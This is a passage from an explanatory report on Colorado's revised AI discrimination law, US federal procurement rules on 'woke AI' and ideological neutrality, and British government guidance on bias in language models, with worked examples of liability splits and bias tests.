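The new rule on fault applies to lawsuits under Colorado's existing discrimination laws. Under this rule, both developers and deployers can be liable, and a court must divide the fault between them. Suppose a court awards a rejected applicant $100,000 and finds the developer 70% at fault for using biased training data and the lender 30% at fault for ignoring the poor results. The developer would normally owe $70,000 and the lender $30,000.

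A developer is liable only if the customer used the program in a way that the developer intended, advertised or agreed to. The act voids contract clauses that shift the cost of one company's own discrimination onto the other. This prevents a large developer from making every customer promise to cover the damages the developer owes.

The plaintiffs in the Workday case have spent years arguing that a developer can be sued at all. Colorado's rule should make that easier to establish, but it creates no new right to sue, and courts may still have to decide whether a particular discrimination law covers a software company. Applicants would also still have to prove the discrimination. The act helps them a little by requiring developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years, but these records cover compliance details, such as version numbers, rather than results for each group.

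### One rejected loan applicant

Suppose a Black woman in Denver applies to an online lender for a home loan. A program the lender bought from a developer scores her at 58 out of 100, below the 60 the lender requires. The program used an income of $40,000, but she earns $52,000. It also approves 60% of white applicants but only 45% of Black applicants with similar finances, which is an impact ratio of 0.75, though nobody has calculated it.

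Under the 2024 act, the lender should have looked for such a gap in its impact assessment, and the developer should have examined the training data for bias. The Attorney General could have sued them for failing to take reasonable care. After the rejection, the woman would have received the main reasons for it and a chance to correct her income figure and appeal.

None of this ever applied. If the lender rejected her in July 2026, she could rely only on the older laws on lending and discrimination, including a federal law that requires lenders to notify people they turn down.

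From January 2027, the lender must post a notice that it uses the program. Within 30 days of rejecting her, it must describe the program's role in the decision and tell her how to find out more, such as who developed the program and where her data came from. It can put all this in the letter that federal law already requires.

She can then have her income corrected, but not the score itself, because the act excludes scores, predictions and opinions. She can still ask for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overturn the decision, and consider the evidence rather than default to the program's output. However, a lender that rejects thousands of people a month might argue that reviewing each case isn't commercially reasonable.

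If she gets the review, the reviewer may see the right income and approve the loan. But the gap of 15 percentage points between Black and white applicants would remain. Her letter describes only her own application, so to detect the gap she would need data on many other applicants, and she would probably have to sue to get it.

### The Attorney General's draft rules

The act leaves many details to the Attorney General, who has to adopt rules by January 1, 2027. The Colorado Department of Law published the first draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), on August 11. It would restore some of what the legislature had removed, including the requirement to give the main reasons for a rejection. A lender would have to name specific reasons, such as the applicant's credit score and length of employment, and couldn't just cite its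 "internal standards". If a score was one of the main reasons, the lender would have to reveal it, so the woman in Denver would learn about her score of 58.

The draft requires developers to describe training data in enough detail to give deployers a "meaningful understanding". Developers must say whether the data was sensitive or biometric, but they don't have to say how many people it included from each group or whether they had checked it for bias.

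The draft also covers "midstream developers", companies that build a product on someone else's system. They must obtain the original developer's documentation and pass it on to their own customers. In the draft's example, a company builds an application on general language models and sells it to other businesses. The requirement could help business customers like these, but the act requires documentation only for systems that developers market or configure for important decisions. The developer of a general model may therefore have no documentation for the midstream developer to pass on.

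### Objections from both sides

The department published a revised draft on October 6 and held a public hearing on October 26. Business groups from technology, banking and other industries asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first obligations (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The department had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw replied that such a promise isn't binding and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. The complaint is fair, because the rules may appear only weeks before they apply.

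The Chamber's main legal objection is to the test for whether a program influenced a decision. The revised draft presumes influence if the program's output was about the applicant, the decision-maker reviewed it, and the decision matched it. A company can rebut this with evidence, for example that the decision-maker independently reviewed substantial information. Crenshaw points out that agreement doesn't prove influence, because a loan officer may agree with a program for separate reasons.

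The objection is logically correct, but the presumption is still sensible because the lender, not the applicant, has the records of how its officer reached the decision. Without it, many companies could also decide for themselves that the act doesn't cover them, as most employers surveyed about New York's law did.

The Chamber also opposed giving applicants the program's final scores, saying they could help people work out how a model operates and commit fraud. It objected to naming every source of personal data because a company may not know where its suppliers got their information.

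Consumer groups wanted stricter rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay. EPIC called the draft a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams testified that "many of the draft rules will allow deployers to continue to avoid responsibility". In July the same groups had asked the department to close loopholes in the act itself. Rules can clarify a vague phrase such as "commercially reasonable", but the department would find it hard to use rules to restore the duty of care, which the legislature deliberately removed.

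There was no sign of final rules by early December 2026. The act should start on January 1 even if the rules aren't ready, because the enacted text doesn't make the start date depend on them. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) states, to the contrary, that the act will start on that date only if the rules are ready. Even after the act starts, the Attorney General can't enforce it while the April order stands.

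### A workable law or a retreat

PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) presents the new act as an improvement that moves the focus from the technology to its real-world outcomes. There is a good case for a narrower law. The 2024 act protected nobody in the two years after it passed, and lawyers could have argued for years over what "reasonable care" meant, whereas it is much easier to check whether a lender sent a letter within 30 days.

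The new act also gives opponents fewer grounds to challenge it in court. It has no exemption for diversity and doesn't push companies to adjust results by group, so the Justice Department's two arguments against the old law would not apply as they stand. The new act could still be challenged on other grounds. xAI has also challenged California's law on disclosing training data, and appealed after a judge refused to block that law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*.

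For discrimination, though, "retreat" is more accurate. The new act deals with outcomes for individuals, but discrimination by a program often becomes visible only when someone compares groups. The yearly reviews and impact assessments would have required companies to look for it, and the new act has no substitute. How much protection Colorado lost is uncertain, because the reviews never began and New York's compulsory audits have produced little public evidence of bias.

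The rule on fault is the part of the new act most likely to prevent discrimination. A developer that could owe most of the damages has a reason to test its program and correct the training data before selling the program. But its lawyers might advise against testing, because a rejected applicant could use the results as evidence.

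## Governments as buyers of AI: American and British rules on bias

A government can set rules for AI through its contracts with suppliers, without passing a law. The Trump administration, which sided with xAI against Colorado's law, has done this since July 2025 to keep what it calls "woke AI" out of federal agencies. The British government's guidance on bias in language models is based on a different idea of bias, and one of the fixes it recommends could count as bias under the American rules.

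### The order on "woke AI"

Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed on July 23, 2025, requires the large language models that agencies buy to follow two principles (*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, Federal Register, 2025). Under the first, truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize accuracy and objectivity, and indicate uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

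The second principle is ideological neutrality. A model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into the output, unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them.

The order describes DEI in AI as:

- suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex
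- manipulating how races and sexes are represented in a model's output
- incorporating concepts such as critical race theory, "transgenderism", unconscious bias and systemic racism
- discriminating by race or sex

Its first example is an image model that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings. This matches the complaints about Google's Gemini in 2024. In another example, a model generated the claim that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse.

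The order mainly addresses slants that developers add, and does little about biases that a model absorbs from web text. A model that makes every surgeon in its stories a man would not obviously break either principle, because nobody intended that result. The last item on the list could cover a program that ranks women's CVs lower, but only if that ranking counts as a form of DEI.

Agencies enforce the order through contracts, and every new contract for a language model must require compliance. If an agency ends the contract because the seller broke it and didn't fix the problem in a reasonable time, the seller pays for removing the model. The order does not apply to AI sold to private customers, and it gives nobody the right to sue the government over a slanted answer.

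### What agencies must ask for

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, issued detailed guidance that December. In Vought (2025), *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, its director tells agencies to request at least four things from a seller:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model card, system card or data card
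- guides or tutorials for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles, which can be an ordinary inbox

Large developers already publish most of this. Since many model cards contain little about bias, a seller could hand over all four without showing how its model handles political topics.

An agency can ask for more if it thinks the planned use requires it, for example when the public will use the model. It can request the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question), a description of the output filters, and the results of the seller's own bias tests. It can also ask about changes the developer made to comply with another government's rules. A developer that had rebalanced its data for the European Union's AI Act might have to disclose that to an American agency.

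Vought tells agencies to make the requirements "material to eligibility and payment". This wording helps an agency end a contract when a seller refuses to correct a violation, so one bad answer from the AI isn't enough to end it. The guidance doesn't apply to national security systems, though Vought encourages agencies to follow it there. It expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticised the guidance for letting sellers evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Both criticisms fit the text. Agencies have to change an existing contract only where practicable, though they should do so before extending it. Some later contract clauses give the government a bigger role in testing.

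### Measuring political bias

One test OMB suggests uses pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester asks for the same thing from two sides, such as a persuasive essay for stricter gun laws and one for looser laws, and compares the answers.

Suppose a developer tests a model on 200 pairs of requests, one left-wing and one right-wing in each. Graders find the two answers equally helpful in 150 pairs, the answer to the left-wing request more helpful in 40, and the answer to the right-wing request more helpful in 10. The model treated the two sides alike 75% of the time and favoured the left in four out of five of the remaining cases. OMB sets no pass mark, so the agency has to decide whether 75% is good enough. The graders' own politics could also affect the count.

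The choice of topics matters as much as the score. A model that argued equally well for and against the claim that vaccines cause autism would look neutral, but it would not be truth-seeking. Someone has to decide which questions have two reasonable sides, and people with different politics will decide differently.

The test also can't show where a slant comes from. The source could be the pretraining text, the example answers in fine-tuning or the system prompt, and each needs a different fix. Agencies can ask what a developer did during training to keep answers factual, but OMB doesn't tell them to ask about the political make-up of the training data.

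### The contract clauses of 2026

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (May 2026) gives the department's contracting officers a clause to insert in contracts. Under the clause, the system's answers must not promote or disadvantage any party, ideology or viewpoint unless a user asks for a particular perspective. The contractor must test for "systematic ideological, demographic, or viewpoint bias", recheck compliance every year, and give notice before material changes to the training data sources, as far as it knows them and can disclose them.

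The word "demographic" covers unequal treatment of groups, which the order mostly leaves out. The department also has its staff consider civil rights before buying an AI system. A supplier to this department therefore has to test for unequal treatment of groups as well as political slant.

If a contractor breaks the clause, the department can give written notice and set a deadline for the contractor to fix the problem at its own expense. After that, the department can withhold payment, suspend parts of the system, record the failure in the contractor's performance evaluation or seek to terminate the contract. The clause does not apply to contracts for managing and operating the department's facilities.

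The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, went through two drafts before issuing its own clause. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the final version drops the ban on "partisan or ideological judgments". A contractor must instead make "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure its model to prioritise accuracy and objectivity. The clause took effect on October 19.

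GSA's clause lets the government run automated tests for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses, and suspend a model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the output materially more biased, and 72 hours to report a material violation of the clause, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. A contractor that loses an order for cause would pay at most 25% of the order's value towards removing the model, or $500,000 on a $2 million order, whereas the executive order set no limit.

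The Pentagon followed on October 20 with a memo that states that compliance is mandatory and provides model contract wording, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026). Pentagon buyers can adapt the wording to the risk of each purchase, so two military contracts may require different evidence of neutrality.

### Has anyone lost a contract?

No agency is publicly known to have ended a contract because a model broke the two principles. Most of the clauses are only months old, and an agency could settle a complaint privately.

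In its best-known clash with an AI supplier, the US government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology after the company resisted a Pentagon demand, reportedly that the military be able to use its model for "all lawful purposes", according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. In August 2026 a federal judge found the government's actions, including the Pentagon's labelling of Anthropic as a supply chain risk, "illegal and baseless" (FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026)). The ruling shows that courts can limit how agencies treat a supplier they disagree with, but the dispute was not about bias, so it is not evidence of how agencies will enforce neutrality.

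### Arguments for and against the order

In the order, Trump argues that developers who pursue diversity goals can distort facts, and that the government is obliged not to buy the result. Gemini's historically false pictures show that this can happen. The order also leaves private customers free to buy what they like, and buyers normally specify what they want. Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, accepts part of the case. She said of testing models for bias that "it's hard to criticize that" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*).

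McSherry objects to the phrase "unsolicited ideological content", which she said could mean very different things to different people. Her organisation had joined EPIC (2026), the Center for Democracy & Technology and Upturn in opposing GSA's second draft. They argued that its neutrality rule was undefined and technically infeasible, and that an administration could use it to press developers into changing their models. The Center's Quinn Anex-Ries thinks the final clause leaves less room for such pressure, though still some. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" and called the original requirement unworkable.

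The order's wording supports the critics. It treats unconscious bias and systemic racism as ideology, although people dispute how far each explains real differences between groups. If an official asked a model why lenders reject more Black applicants, a truthful answer would summarise the research, including work by scholars who blame systemic racism and by those who don't. An official relying on the order's list could call that answer a breach of neutrality. Vought left the words "such as DEI" out of his version of the principle, which makes this reading a little harder to apply.

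The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, raised the more practical objection that companies reselling models "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, whose platform runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for everything those models do (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

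The "reasonable efforts" wording addresses much of that complaint, but it creates a gap. GSA's clause now binds subcontractors only if they handle government data. If a reseller runs a downloaded model on its own servers, the model's developer never sees that data, so it has no duty under the clause. The reseller can add instructions or filters, but the developer, which chose the training data, doesn't have to change anything.

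### The British guidance

The British government's *LLM Bias* advises teams that build and run services on language models. It defines bias as "the systematic favouring of certain groups, perspectives, or outcomes over others", and its examples include models that assume doctors are men and nurses are women. It traces such biases mainly to human writing but offers no method for cleaning a pretraining dataset, which most of these teams could not access. Most of its fixes apply to the prompt or the output, and the rest involve retraining a finished model.

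The guidance uses the word "must" in places, but it has no penalties and no named enforcer, so it doesn't bind anyone by itself. A contract could make it binding, and British discrimination law applies whether or not a team follows the guidance.

Suppose a local council wants a chatbot to answer residents' questions about help with rent, and plans to pay a developer to use the underlying model. The council first answers four questions. Each answer gives a level, and the highest one applies.

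| Question | Level if yes |
|---|---|
| Does the output influence decisions such as hiring, loans or medical triage? | High |
| Does the public see it? | High |
| Does it reach users outside the organisation? | Medium |
| Is it only for internal use? | Low |

The chatbot is open to the public, so its level starts at High. The council then checks four triggers (age, socioeconomic content, open-ended answers and political topics), any of which raises the level by one step. Rent is a socioeconomic matter and the chatbot gives open-ended answers, so the level becomes Critical.

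Almost every chatbot writes free text, so under the same rules a museum's public chatbot for opening hours would also be Critical and need a monthly external audit. The guidance is meant to spare low-risk services unnecessary work, but it barely distinguishes between levels of risk for public chatbots.

A Critical service needs the tests and fixes for every level. The council would run BBQ, the benchmark of ambiguous questions, and have people from varied backgrounds judge the answers. It would also ask pairs of questions that differ in one detail, such as "I'm 27 and behind on my rent" and "I'm 72 and behind on my rent". If the chatbot suggests applying for help in 80% of its answers to the younger person and 70% of its answers to the older one, the gap is ten percentage points.

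The council sets its own limit on bias, records the reason and names who approved it. With a limit of five points, an automatic check would block the release, but the council could choose a more lenient limit, as Microsoft's teams can. After the release, the council samples real conversations and automatically restores an earlier version if the bias exceeds the limit.

The Bias Score is the difference between male and female terms in a model's output. The Stereotype Index, one of the recommended measures, is ambiguously defined as "the squared sum of bias scores". Suppose the score is +0.3 for engineers, who are mostly men in the output, and −0.3 for nurses, who are mostly women. Adding the scores before squaring gives 0, as if there were no stereotypes. The intended calculation is presumably to square each score before adding, which gives 0.18.

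To narrow the gap, the council can start with an instruction in the system prompt and a few example answers. It can then filter the output and send uncertain cases to a person. A Critical service also needs human approval of decisions, a way to appeal, fine-tuning on examples from under-represented groups, and reinforcement learning that penalises stereotypes. A council that rents its model may not be able to do the fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The guidance is inconsistent about fine-tuning, since its text reserves changes to the model for Critical services but its table also requires fine-tuning at High.

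*LLM Bias* cites research in which fine-tuning on as few as 30,000 examples significantly reduced bias scores. A council that tries this should also fine-tune a model on ordinary examples for comparison, as Görge and colleagues recommend.

### Selling to both governments

The two governments agree that a model shouldn't favour a political perspective, and the British list of triggers includes politics. Otherwise, they mostly use "bias" to mean different things.

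| | American order and contracts | British guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main meaning of bias | An ideological slant, especially one a developer adds | Unequal treatment or portrayal of groups, learned mainly from text |
| Typical test | Paired political requests | BBQ, or the same question about different groups |
| Who judges the result | The agency | The team running the service |
| After a failure | Repairs at the seller's expense, then withheld payment or termination | A blocked release or a return to an earlier version |

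The definitions conflict over a common fix. The British guidance recommends telling a model in its system prompt to "consider demographic balance", which would make some of the surgeons in its stories women. But the American order lists manipulating "racial or sexual representation in model outputs" as a form of DEI, so an agency could treat the same instruction as a violation.

A developer selling to both governments could limit the instruction to cases where the facts don't determine a person's sex or race, so that the model would still depict the Founding Fathers accurately. It could also disclose the instruction to American buyers, because the order lets sellers meet the neutrality principle by disclosing the system prompt. The cautious choice would be to leave the instruction out of the American version, which is feasible because system prompts are easy to change for each customer. Rebalanced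 training data is harder to undo, and a developer with one model for all its customers would have to defend the rebalancing to both governments.

The developer would need to run both kinds of test, and the Department of Energy's clause already requires something close to that. The developer should also keep the results separate, because a model can give equally good answers to Democrats and Republicans and still give answers based on the assumption that a 72-year-old can't use a computer.
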